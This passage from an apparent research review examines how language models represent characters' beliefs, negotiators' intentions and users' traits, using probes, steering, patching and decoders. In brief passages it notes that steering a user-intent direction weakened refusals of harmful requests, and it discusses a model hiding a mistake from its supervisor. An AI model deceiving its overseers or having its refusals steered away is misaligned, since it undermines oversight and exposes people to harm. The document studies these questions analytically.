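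Zhu and colleagues tried four directions. One was random, one pointed towards "true for the protagonist", and one pointed away from "true for the oracle". The last was the joint direction, which they took from the four-way probe's weights for "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle". These are the percentages of correct answers on 100 stories, each in a true-belief and a false-belief version:

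| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both right | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Protagonist | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from oracle | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Joint | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

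The random direction made almost no difference, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect of the joint direction. The protagonist direction did little more, although it came from probes that decode the protagonist's belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger oracle signal may have masked it. Mistral's results fit that explanation, since pushing away from the oracle's belief raised its false-belief accuracy by 16 points, but the same push did not raise DeepSeek's.

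Steering along the joint direction also left unrelated abilities intact. Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 57.5% without steering and 57.7% with it.

### Better tracking or a shifted answer

Only one of the four combinations of story and statement is true for the protagonist and false for the oracle: the story in which Noor misses the swap, paired with the statement about oat milk. The joint direction may therefore push the model towards treating the character as having missed the event, or towards naming the old state of the world (oat milk) over the new one (almond milk). Either effect would raise accuracy on false-belief stories and lower it on true-belief stories, even if the model became no better at telling the two kinds of story apart.

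The share of stories with both versions right is a stricter measure, because a model that always names the old state gets only one version right. The published percentages are enough to work out how often each pattern of answers occurred, if we count every wrong answer as a choice of the other state:

| Answers to the two versions of a story | Mistral, unsteered | Mistral, joint direction | DeepSeek, unsteered | DeepSeek, joint direction |
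|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 31 | 58 | 37 | 38 |
| New state both times | 64 | 27 | 36 | 25 |
| Old state both times | 2 | 8 | 10 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 7 | 17 | 1 |

Steering mostly ended Mistral's tendency to name the new state whether or not the character had seen the swap, and most of the stories where it had done so became fully correct. A shifted bias could produce much of this apparent improvement in belief tracking. Suppose the model computes a score for the old state and names that state when the score passes a threshold. The score is higher when the character misses the swap, but the threshold is so high that unsteered Mistral names the old state in only 33% of false-belief stories and 5% of true-belief stories. Lowering the threshold would raise both rates, but it would raise the false-belief rate more because more false-belief scores lie just below the threshold.

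Psychologists separate the two explanations with a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the rate of naming the old state when it is the right answer, F is the rate when it is the wrong answer, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For Mistral, d′ is 1.20 without steering and 1.45 with it. If steering had only lowered the threshold for naming the old state, true-belief accuracy would have been about 79% at a false-belief accuracy of 66%, but it was 85%. That six-point gap is too small to establish that sensitivity improved. Mistral may already have had the information about what each character saw, and steering may have made it use that information more often.

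For DeepSeek, the stricter measure shows no benefit. The share of stories in which the model answered both versions correctly rose by one percentage point, less than with the random direction. The number of stories in which it named the old state both times rose from 10 to 36.

Another problem is that steering along the joint direction seems to have shifted DeepSeek towards both the letter a) and the old state. Zhu and colleagues print every answer that this steering turned from right to wrong or the reverse. Of DeepSeek's 59 changed answers, 56 moved from option b) to option a), while only 38 moved from wrong to right. Option a) named the old state in 45 of the 56.

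Counting the stories that a model gets right in both versions does not guard against a preference for one letter. In all 16 stories that the appendix prints in both versions, the correct letter stays the same, because the order of the options changes along with the right answer. A model that always chose a) would get both versions right whenever a) was correct. If the other stories follow the same pattern, unsteered DeepSeek chose the same wrong letter twice, mostly b), in the 17 stories where it got both versions wrong. Steering raised DeepSeek's accuracy averaged over the two versions from 60% to 68.5%, but some of that gain probably came from weakening its preference for b).

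Mistral shows no such preference. Of its 33 newly correct false-belief answers, 18 moved to a) and 15 to b). In 13 of the 33, the unsteered model had already described the belief correctly but given the wrong letter. For example, it answered "b) Kofi believes the weather is perfect for sailing (but he is wrong)" when the correct letter was a). Grading the sentences instead of the letters would put unsteered accuracy at 46% or higher. Grading also accounts for three of the ten true-belief answers that became wrong, because the steered model gave the correct letter in a format that the program didn't accept. The other seven named the old state, sometimes with a note such as "(initially)".

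### Transfer to other questions

BigToM also has questions about what a character will do next (the action task) and what belief explains an action in the story (the backward task). The backward task is harder because the story doesn't say whether the character noticed the event. Zhu and colleagues took the joint direction from the original belief questions and applied it to both tasks without refitting it.

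On the action task, Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40%, while its true-belief accuracy fell only from 92% to 90%. The share with both answers right rose from 26% to 33% for Mistral and from 31% to 37% for DeepSeek. This is better evidence for a representation of belief than DeepSeek's result on the original task, because the model had to name an action and true-belief accuracy barely fell.

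The results on the backward task look more like a shift in bias. Mistral gained 16 points on false-belief stories and lost 18 on true-belief stories, while DeepSeek gained 7 and lost 7.

The direction also carried over to the ToMi stories, where Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. Overall accuracy on ToMi rose by only 1.9 points, so if false-belief questions make up more than about a quarter of the set, accuracy on the other questions must have fallen.

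### Steering without a probe

*Contrastive activation addition*, the method of Rimsky and colleagues, finds a steering direction by subtraction. Bortoletto and colleagues took a story and question p, a correct completion c⁺ and an incorrect completion c⁻, and recorded the residual stream a(p, c) at one layer for each completion. The steering vector is the average difference over a set D of such examples:

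v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

They multiplied v by a chosen strength and added it at every token after the prompt. The method needs one vector per layer, so Llama-2-70B requires 80 vectors, compared with 5,120 probes for inference-time intervention. They computed the vectors from the original belief questions and reused them for the other two tasks. The table gives the percentage of stories with both versions right, before and after steering:

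| Model | Belief | Action | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 → 54 | 44 → 54 | 44 → 54 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55 → 57 | 37 → 53 | 55 → 57 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35 → 66 | 37 → 55 | 33 → 59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47 → 91 | 38 → 54 | 31 → 87 |
| Llama-2-70B | 78 → 95 | 48 → 73 | 32 → 83 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56 → 89 | 52 → 60 | 52 → 80 |

Inference-time intervention did less on the same models. On the belief task it raised Llama-2-13B-chat from 47% to 59% and left Llama-2-70B at 78%.

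The results for the larger models are hard to explain as a change of bias. In Llama-2-13B-chat, false-belief accuracy rose from 56% to 94%, but true-belief accuracy also rose, from 84% to 97%, and a shift towards the old state would have lowered it. The same vector was used for every story, so it cannot itself contain what Noor or anyone else believes, and the steered model must have computed that from the story.

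The smallest models give weaker evidence. Without steering, Llama-2-7B scored 44% on true-belief stories, on false-belief stories and on both together, in all three tasks. Its chat version scored 56%, 56% and 55% on the belief task. We would expect these scores if the correct answers were split 44 to 56 between two letters and each model nearly always chose a different one. A rise from 44% to 54% could then mean little more than a change of preferred letter.

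It's also unclear how specific the vector is to beliefs. It comes from the contrast between correct and incorrect completions, so it could partly represent a correct answer to any question of this form. When Bortoletto and colleagues tested steering on BigToM's control stories, such as the one in which a musician starts to play, accuracy rose in every model. They take this as a sign that steering does no harm, but the character has nothing to miss in those stories, so some of the benefit must come from something other than tracking false beliefs.

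Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, investigated what such a vector changes inside the model. They steered Gemma-3-4B with vectors from 752 BigToM examples, half true-belief and half false-belief. On 1,000 false-belief questions, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Steering corrected 217 wrong answers, so it must also have made about 75 right answers wrong.

Guessing between two options would score 50%, so the steered model was still below chance. A vector that made the model's choices more random would also have raised accuracy. True-belief scores would help to rule this out, but Chulo and Joshi report none. They also do not say whether the test stories were separate from those used to create the vectors, which matters because BigToM has only 200 story templates.

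Their main claim is that emotional processing mediates the improvement. They trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions", such as perceiving an emotion or questioning an assumption, on short first-person texts that Gemma-3-4B itself generated. They then counted the layers between 10 and 20 in which each probe detected its action. Steering raised the count for emotion perception by 1.73 layers on average and lowered that for questioning by 1.24.

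Simple arithmetic could account for these changes. Adding a vector v to an activation x changes a linear probe's score from w·x + b to w·x + w·v + b, so the score moves by w·v on every story, whether or not the answer changes. Chulo and Joshi steered layers 14 to 30, which overlap with the layers they counted. The emotion probes may have responded only because their directions partly aligned with the steering vector. To show mediation, the researchers would have to cancel the change along the emotion directions, keep the rest of the vector, and check whether the improvement disappeared. They did not run that test or compare their vector with a random one. The shifts are a correlation and don't support the conclusion that the model attributes beliefs through emotional understanding.

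### How a model looks up a belief

Steering shows that an activation can affect an answer, but reveals little about the steps in between. Prakash and colleagues traced these steps using stories simple enough to change one element at a time. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, with instructions to answer "unknown" if the character has no way of knowing.

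The researchers chose three models that scored above 80% both with and without a statement about who can see whom:

| Model | Accuracy without visibility statements | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |

All three are instruction-tuned. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 86.5% without visibility statements and 43.3% with them, but the prompt contains six numbered instructions, so the drop may reflect difficulty following instructions. The experiments do not establish whether pretraining alone produces the mechanism.

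Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a *lookback*. The model stores a piece of information at one token together with a label for finding it, which they call an address. A later token carries a matching label, called a pointer. Attention compares the two and brings the stored information forward. In an attention head, the weight that token t gives to an earlier token s is proportional to

exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

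where the vector qₜ comes from the pointer, kₛ comes from the address, and d is the length of both vectors. When they match, their product is large and most of the attention goes to the right token.

The question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" takes five steps:

1. The model marks Bob, the bottle and beer as the first character, object and drink, and marks Carla, the cup and coffee as the second. The researchers call these marks *ordering identifiers*.
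2. Copies of the identifiers for Carla and the cup reach the word "coffee", where they form an address. The identifier for "second drink" is stored beside them.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of the same two identifiers reach the last token of the prompt and form a pointer.
4. In the *binding lookback*, the pointer matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves the identifier "second drink", but not yet the word.
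5. In the *answer lookback*, "second drink" becomes a pointer in turn and retrieves the word "coffee".

The researchers tested this account on 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly, patching one set of activations at a time. The table shows the results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

| Activations replaced | Layers with an effect | What the model then answers |
|---|---|---|
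| Last token | 34–52 | The original story's drink in the position of the other story's answer |
| Last token | After 56 | The other story's answer |
| The two drinks | 33–38 | The other drink in the original story |
| Characters and objects, with the drinks held fixed | 20–34 | The other drink in the original story |

The first row gives the strongest evidence. The right answer was coffee, the second drink, in the original story and tea, the first drink, in the other. When the researchers copied the last token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the right answer to neither question. The copied activation must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.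 General damage would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answer so consistently.

To test the binding lookback, the researchers reversed the order of the story's two sentences and copied the activation for each drink from the reversed story onto the same word in the original. Because the word was the same, the two activations could differ only in information about order and context. Patching the early layers didn't have the predicted effect, but patching between layers 33 and 38 made the model switch its answer to the other drink.

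Changing the identifiers at the names and objects served as a control. When the drinks' activations were held fixed, the new pointer no longer matched the old address, and the model answered with the wrong drink. When those activations could also update, the pointer and address changed together and the answer mostly stayed the same, as the account predicts.

So far, the mechanism needs very little that is specific to minds, because finding what Carla put in the cup is enough to answer correctly what she believes is in it. The difference between belief and reality matters more when the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob now knows about the coffee in the cup, but Carla still doesn't know about the beer in the bottle.

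Here the researchers found evidence for a *visibility lookback*. They took a story in which the character could not observe the other's actions and patched in activations from a version in which the character could. Patching the visibility sentences changed the answer from "unknown" to the correct drink in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens had the same effect after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31 neither patch worked alone, but patching both together worked from layer 10 onwards. We would expect this if the model had split a marker into an address in the visibility sentence and a pointer in the later text, because replacing only one leaves a mismatch.

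The researchers are less certain about what the visibility lookback retrieves. They suspect it fetches the observed character's ordering identifier, which lets the model find what that character did. They tested this by blocking attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, which reduced the effect of patching. They call this interpretation speculative, although this is the part of the mechanism that most resembles reasoning about another person's knowledge.

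The same procedure appeared in the other two models. With three characters, three objects and three drinks but no visibility statements, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct still used the binding and answer lookbacks. None of the three models could reliably answer the three-character questions with visibility statements, so the researchers did not trace that case.

They also found preliminary evidence in BigToM. The answer to one story was "thrilling plot", the first state mentioned in it, while the answer to Noor's story was almond milk, the second state mentioned. Copying the last token's activation from the "thrilling plot" story into Noor's between layers 33 and 51 changed the model's answer to oat milk, the first state in Noor's story. The parts of the activation that carried this information differed significantly between BigToM and the restaurant stories, so a steering direction from one set of stories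 might fail on another even when the model solves both in the same way.

The lookback account also suggests why a belief that can be decoded can still be hard to steer. A probe applied to a story and a statement detects whether the statement matches the character's belief. A model answering a question may instead carry a reference such as "the second drink" until the last few steps, without judging whether any statement is true.

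### Components shared with other tasks

If models keep track of beliefs by looking up people and objects, the same components could serve other tasks. *On Emergent Social World Models* tests whether belief reasoning shares components with pragmatic language understanding (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony). Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. Accuracy on belief and other theory-of-mind tasks also predicted pragmatic accuracy better than general language scores did.

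A correlation could arise because larger models are better at everything, so the researchers also removed parts of 20 models. They borrowed the procedure from brain-imaging research. First, they gave a model questions that require reasoning about mental states and similar questions that don't. One pair used the ultimatum game, in which Nora offers Ben a share of some money and Ben can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A glitch records her fair offer as one euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora's intentions, while the control question is how much money he ends up with.

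The researchers then looked for units (single entries of a layer's output) whose activations differed between the two kinds of question. They selected at most 1% of all units and set them to zero. For comparison, they removed an equal number of units whose activations differed least.

Removing the selected units reduced accuracy by 0.25 on mental-state tasks and 0.30 on pragmatic tasks, measured on the regression's scale. These reductions were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from removing the comparison units, so most of the reduction came from removing that many units of any kind. If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, a difference of 0.06 is between one and two percentage points for a model that scores 60%.

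The extra damage is statistically credible for both mental-state and pragmatic tasks, which supports the idea that they share some units. The evidence that the shared units are specifically social is weaker. The researchers predicted a larger loss on pragmatic tasks than on general language tasks, but the data did not establish one. Only removing the units selected with the belief stories or the economic games reliably did more damage than removing the comparison units on both mental-state and pragmatic tasks, and removing the economic-game units also lowered general language scores. Removing the units selected with questions about communicative intent, which should have been the closest match to pragmatics, did not reliably do more damage than removing the comparison units.

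Removing the selected units also reduced accuracy on *entity tracking*, the ability to follow objects' locations and contents as they change in a text. We would expect this from the lookback mechanism, which finds Carla's belief by tracking Carla, the cup and the coffee. Part of what belief reasoning and pragmatics share may be a way of keeping people and things distinct, which any complicated text requires.

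### What an intervention can show about use

An intervention can change an answer by altering a representation the model normally uses, or by triggering something the model doesn't use on ordinary text. The second possibility is a particular concern with strong steering.

For example, suppose activations along some direction range from −3 to 3 in ordinary stories. A later component makes the word "oat" more likely, but it responds only to values above 5, so no ordinary story activates it. Adding 6 along the direction gives values between 3 and 9, which activates the component in many stories and changes the answers. A researcher would see a large and specific effect, although the unmodified model never used this component. A random direction would probably not activate the component, so the usual control would not expose the problem. Scores on unrelated tests might not change either.

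Varying the steering strength can help test whether steering changes answers through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. This is less likely if answers change while activations stay within their normal range. In Zhu's experiments, steering along the joint direction consistently raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy, which is mildly reassuring, but stronger steering also produced more answers that the grading program couldn't use.

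Patching reduces the risk because the replacement activation comes from a real story. Prakash and colleagues also used a narrower version that replaces only part of an activation:

h_new = W h_other + (I − W) h_original

The matrix W keeps the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions, and I − W keeps the rest. The new activation therefore takes its value along those directions from another story and leaves the rest unchanged. Each part comes from an activation the model produced on its own, but the combination can still be unusual because the last token may now point to something that the rest of the story doesn't support.

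Removing units instead tests whether the model depends on them. If a unit is rarely near zero, setting it to zero can disrupt the model because the value is unusual, and that disruption can look like evidence that the model uses the unit. Removal, like patching, can also miss a unit that the model does use if another component can do the same job. *On Emergent Social World Models* acknowledges that its method gives only a coarse picture and recommends patching and similar techniques for more precision.

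A stronger test of Zhu's joint direction would combine steering with patching. Researchers could measure the activation along that direction when Noor misses the swap, then insert that value into the version in which she sees it. If the model's answer changed from almond milk to oat milk, a difference that occurs naturally between the two stories would be enough to change the belief it reports. The reverse replacement should change the answer from oat milk to almond milk. If the order of the options varied independently of the right answer, a general preference for the old state or for one answer letter could not explain both results.

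## Decoding intentions, desires and traits of conversation partners

*NegotiationToM* (2024), a benchmark built from negotiation transcripts, defines desires as fulfilled or unfulfilled, whereas beliefs are true or false. Under this definition, a person can want something without being committed to getting it. The benchmark treats an intention as a plan for reaching a goal, based on the person's beliefs and desires.

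Suppose two campers are dividing up food, water and firewood, and one says, "My son gets cold at night, but you can have all the water." The speaker probably wants firewood, but the intention is harder to label. The speaker could be describing a need, asking for sympathy, proposing a trade, or giving up water they don't need because there is a stream nearby, and several of these could be true at once. By contrast, Noor's belief about the milk is easy to label because the story specifies what she saw.

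*NegotiationToM* derives its intention labels from the negotiation strategies that annotators assigned to each utterance. A label therefore records how a reader classified the utterance, which may differ from what the speaker intended. Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind*, cite a human score of only 43.8% for identifying the belief, desire and intention all correctly on this benchmark. The benchmark's "beliefs" are also harder than Noor's because they concern what one negotiator thinks the other wants.

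### Questioning a second copy of the model

*CoSToM* starts from a mismatch between what a model can infer and what it does. In the paper's example, a model correctly answers that the other negotiator wants firewood, but offers water when told only to continue the negotiation. To find where the model represents such mental states, the researchers used two copies of it:

1. The first copy, the encoder, reads the dialogue, and the researchers record its activations at one layer.
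2. They insert those activations into the second copy, the decoder, which receives a question about a speaker's belief, desire or intention but not the text of the dialogue.
3. They compare the decoder's answer with the annotators' label.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the negotiation dialogues, averaged over the two speakers:

| Layer | Llama-3-8B: intention | Llama-3-8B: desire | Llama-3-8B: belief | Qwen2.5-7B: intention | Qwen2.5-7B: desire | Qwen2.5-7B: belief |
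|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 36 | 22 | 18 | 36 | 24 |
| 2 | 14 | 39 | 26 | 18 | 36 | 27 |
| 6 | 12 | 37 | 24 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| 10 | 6 | 19 | 12 | 6 | 26 | 26 |
| 15 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 22 |
| 24 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 6 |

*CoSToM* concludes that models encode mental states mainly in their first few layers and that the information then decays. But the decoder may be inferring the mental states itself, since it is also a language model and can work out from a transcript what a speaker wants. At layer 0, activations hold little more than the words of the dialogue, so the decoder receives something close to the transcript. Its accuracy there is therefore a rough baseline for what it can infer alone, and in these dialogues no later layer exceeds that baseline by more than about four points.

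This makes the readout less strict than a linear probe, because a decoder can itself combine separate facts, such as what Noor saw and what a statement says. Low accuracy also doesn't show that the information is absent. The researchers did not train the decoder to read activations from deep layers, which may be in a format it can't use, so accuracy could fall after layer 6 even if the information is still there.

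*CoSToM* also fitted linear classifiers to each layer and again found most of the usable information in the early layers. This supports the paper's conclusion, although a classifier on early layers could do well by detecting which items a speaker mentions.

Intentions had the lowest accuracy in the negotiations, but not in a second set of dialogues, in which one person tries to persuade another. There, the Llama-3 decoder identified the intention of the person being persuaded 88% of the time at layer 0, compared with 72% for their desire and 58% for their belief. It identified the persuader's intention only 43% of the time at its best layer. This large gap between speakers in the same conversations may come from the answer options, since a question with one very common answer is easy to get right. The paper also reports that Llama-3 represents the persuader's belief best at layer 2, desire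 at layer 4 and intention at layer 6, and compares this order to human cognitive development. But the peaks exceed the next-best layers by about one point, and the results for the person being persuaded do not follow the same order.

The steering in *CoSToM* is a form of training. The researchers kept the decoder fixed, measured the error in its answers, and used that error to train small sets of extra weights in the encoder's early layers. Accuracy rose from 2% to 51% for one negotiator's desire at layer 24, and from 51% to 99% for the persuader's desire at layer 2. Because the training used the correct labels, the extra weights may have added information that the original model did not represent.

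The researchers then had the trained model write the next line of each negotiation. Human graders gave its replies 0.485 out of 1 for reasoning about mental states, compared with 0.165 for the original Llama-3. The scoring guide inflates this gain because it reserves full marks for explicit phrases such as "You believe that..." and gives zero to replies without psychological wording. The score for negotiating strategy, which rose from 0.46 to 0.595, is better evidence that the model uses what it infers. However, training extra weights across much more of the model on the same questions raised that score nearly as much, to 0.56.

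### A decoder and a linear probe on the same dialogues

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced an earlier form of this readout in *LatentQA*, where they fine-tuned the decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. Jafari and colleagues compared a decoder of this kind with linear probes in Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. One task was to recover what each speaker wanted in 100 test dialogues from CaSiNo, the collection of camping negotiations from which *NegotiationToM* takes its strategy labels.

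The linear probes seem to have done about as well as guessing. Averaged over all models and layers, they scored 16% for one speaker, 20% for the other and 3% for both. If the answer is a full ranking of the three items, there are six possibilities, so guessing would be right 17% of the time for each speaker and 3% for both. The decoder did much better, scoring 62% and 70% for the two speakers and 46% for both on the middle layer of the largest model.

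Jafari and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many activations, since the probe used only the final token's activations and the decoder used those of every token. The decoder could also have inferred the speakers' priorities itself. It already scored 63% and 55% for the two speakers at layer 5, so processing between there and the middle layer helped with only one of them. Giving the same decoder the plain transcript would show how much of its accuracy depends on the activations.

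Their other reading task was to predict the price that a buyer or seller had in mind while haggling over secondhand goods. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in prices that the predictions explain. The best linear probe reached 0.62 and the best decoder 0.98. Secondhand goods vary widely in price and people often name figures when they haggle, so a decoder could score well by repeating a number from the conversation.

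The researchers also altered the model's activations until the decoder gave the correct belief, desire or intention, and then had the model write the next utterance. Three stronger language models judged whether the altered or the unaltered model came closer to what the person had said. Leaving out ties, the altered model won 67% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters and 63% at 8 billion. In the intention tests, the alteration used the label of the same utterance that the model's output was compared with, which gave the model a hint about the answer. The result therefore shows that the researchers could push the model towards a given intention, but not that the model had already inferred it.

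### What chat models infer about their users

The model reads about the speakers in these negotiations, but a chat model also talks with a user itself. Researchers have mostly probed for the user's traits. An early example is TalkTuner, a dashboard that Chen and colleagues described in 2024. They trained linear probes to detect a chat model's assumptions about its user, such as age and education, and used the probes to change those assumptions.

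Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, point out that a language model wrote the training conversations for those probes and often conveyed a user's traits through stereotypes. The probes therefore could not separate what a user had said from what a stereotype implied. They built 14,000 conversations from templates instead and tested three instruction-tuned models. They trained their probes on introductions in which the user either stated a trait, such as their age, or gave no information, and the probes reached 100% accuracy on these introductions.

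The researchers then applied the probes to conversations in which the user never stated a trait but mentioned foods or hobbies associated with a group. With stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, up from 7.4% with neutral topics. When asked directly about the user's demographic traits, the three models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases. Direct questions can therefore miss an assumption that a probe detects. But the probe reads the activations after an inserted sentence such as "I think the race of this user is", so the model may infer the trait only when that sentence prompts it.

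Steering along the probe's weights worked when the user had stated a trait that later topics contradicted. The model then rated the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations. A direction that can insert an assumption may still be unable to remove one, since steering towards "no information" generally failed, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when writing stories or giving advice.

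*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt probes trained on stated traits. Using a measure that weights rare and common answers equally, such probes scored up to 0.99 on new examples of the same kind, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing gives 0.34. The labels for the natural conversations were the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so the test measured how well a probe predicts the model's assumptions.

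Their own method learns to read and write those assumptions together. A matrix A compresses the activation h at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, v = Ah. A matrix B then writes them into a second copy of the model that has seen only the question:

h′ = h₂ + Bv

Here h₂ is the second copy's own activation. Training adjusts only A and B, so that the second copy gives the same answers about the user as the first. To steer, the researchers apply contrastive activation addition to v, comparing users whom the model places in different groups, and add the result through B. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers about the user that changed to the target:

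| Model | Learned direction | Difference of ordinary activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 | 38 | 27 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44 | 21 | 15 |

The learned direction has an advantage in this test, because training optimised B to change answers to the same questions. The direction is also not very selective. When the researchers steered one trait in Llama, answers about the other twelve traits changed 37% of the time on average.

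One of the thirteen traits is the user's intent, which can be benign or adversarial. Steering Llama's representation of intent towards benign made it refuse fewer harmful requests, while steering its representation of the user's gender had no more effect than steering in a random direction. This is the most direct evidence here that a model uses an inference about its partner's aims. However, the direction for intent is nearly the same as the directions for a hostile or friendly style and for distrust or trust of AI, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. Also, about half of the training conversations were adversarial prompts from a separate collection. The trait that Holmov and colleagues call intent may be closer to a general impression of whether the user seems hostile, and it is much less specific than a negotiator's plan to give up water for firewood.

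A model's assumption about a user can also be wrong. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) inferred this assumption from the model's behaviour, for example by asking it to write a short biography of the user and checking which gender it chose. They trained a *LatentQA* decoder on synthetic prompts and tested it on PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly, and matched the gender implied by the model's behaviour 73% of the time. The decoder beat a linear probe at matching the implied gender, but the probe was at a disadvantage because it was trained on users' actual gender.

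Choi and colleagues also found that decoding from a single middle layer was often enough to read an assumption, but reliable steering required decoding from all layers at once. Decoding can therefore read an assumption correctly and still miss part of what controls the model's behaviour.

These assumptions can change during a conversation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that in Llama 3.2 3B, probes for the user's age detected a change of user immediately if it was announced in the conversation, and within one or two turns if it was not. The model rarely acknowledged the change.

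### How the evidence compares with that for beliefs

The evidence that models represent intentions is weaker than the evidence that they represent characters' beliefs. The negotiation studies have no matched pairs like the two versions of Noor's story. A comparable test would end two dialogues with the same offer, honest in one and a bluff in the other, and check whether a linear probe could distinguish them. Intentions are easier to label for agents without language, because their later moves show what they planned.

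The user studies are closer to the case of a model working under a human supervisor, because the supervisor would be giving it instructions. But they are imperfect substitutes for a live exchange, because Neplenbroek and colleagues simulated their users and the natural conversations in the other two main studies are recordings. *Language Models Model Us* argues that sustained deception requires a strong model of the listener's beliefs. A user's age and gender reveal little about those beliefs. A model hiding a mistake from its supervisor would have to track what the supervisor has checked and still believes, which is closer to Noor's false belief than to any trait in the user studies. Researchers could test for this by fitting a probe to stories like Noor's and applying it to conversations in which the user missed the swap.

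## Decoding opponents while a language model plays

In a game, the researcher can set the hidden fact, such as the card an opponent holds, and so knows the correct label for every example, whereas labelling a negotiator's intentions takes an annotator's judgment. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used three games to probe Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B just before each model chose a move. All three models are instruction-tuned, and the researchers did not train them on the games.

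### The games and their hidden variables

In a *repeated matrix game*, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives each player's payoff for every pair of choices. The prompt contains the table and the moves from up to 30 earlier rounds. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer. A program generated both players' earlier moves at random, so the model chooses only the next move.

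The researchers used matrix games to probe for two other variables. One is the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In this version, the prompt includes no earlier rounds, so the model has to work from the payoffs. The other variable is the opponent's type. For this, the prompt describes two possible opponents without revealing which one the model faces.

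In *generalized Kuhn poker*, three copies of the model each receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20. They bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card among the players who haven't folded wins the pot. The hidden variable is an opponent's card.

Four copies of the model play *The Chameleon*, a party game in which all the players see a category and 16 possible secret words. Every player except one, the chameleon, learns the secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue. The ordinary players have to infer from the clues who the chameleon is, and then everyone votes. If the vote picks out the chameleon, the chameleon can still win by inferring the word. In one game the word was "industrial revolution" and the clues were "Factory", "Innovation", "Steam" and "Coal".

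The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's move, and fitted linear probes to it. They chose the layer using validation games and tested the probes on separate games. For comparison, they asked the model directly about the same variable, such as which card another player was most likely to hold.

### Probes and the models' own reports

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium, the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. For the secret word, asking the model worked better. The researchers had not trained a probe for the secret word because there was only one game for each of the 1,168 words, so a classifier with one output per word would have been tested on words absent from its training data. Instead, they measured how closely the activation aligned with the model's own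 vectors for the 16 candidate words. This method is weaker than a trained probe, so the result does not show that the model's answer contained information missing from its activations.

The other four comparisons favour the probes for a different reason. A probe for the opponent's strategy learned from about 2,600 games with known answers, while the model had only the prompt. Suppose an opponent plays A 63% of the time and chose A in the only round so far. A model might report that this opponent always plays A, which is 37 percentage points too high. If opponents' strategies are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the best estimate after one A is 67%, and a trained probe can learn to make similarly cautious estimates. A poker probe can likewise learn how the model being probed tends to bet with each card. Some of the gap between decoded and reported beliefs may therefore come from the probe's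 training. Fitting a simple correction to the models' reports on the same training games would make the comparison fairer.

The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and reasoning can change a report a great deal. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players earn more by cooperating than by both defecting, but each is individually better off defecting. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after every sentence, asked which of five kinds of opponent it faced, and read the probabilities of the possible answers. They did not train a probe for this. The table compares its answers and choices before and after reasoning:

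| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of the best move, before | Probability of the best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
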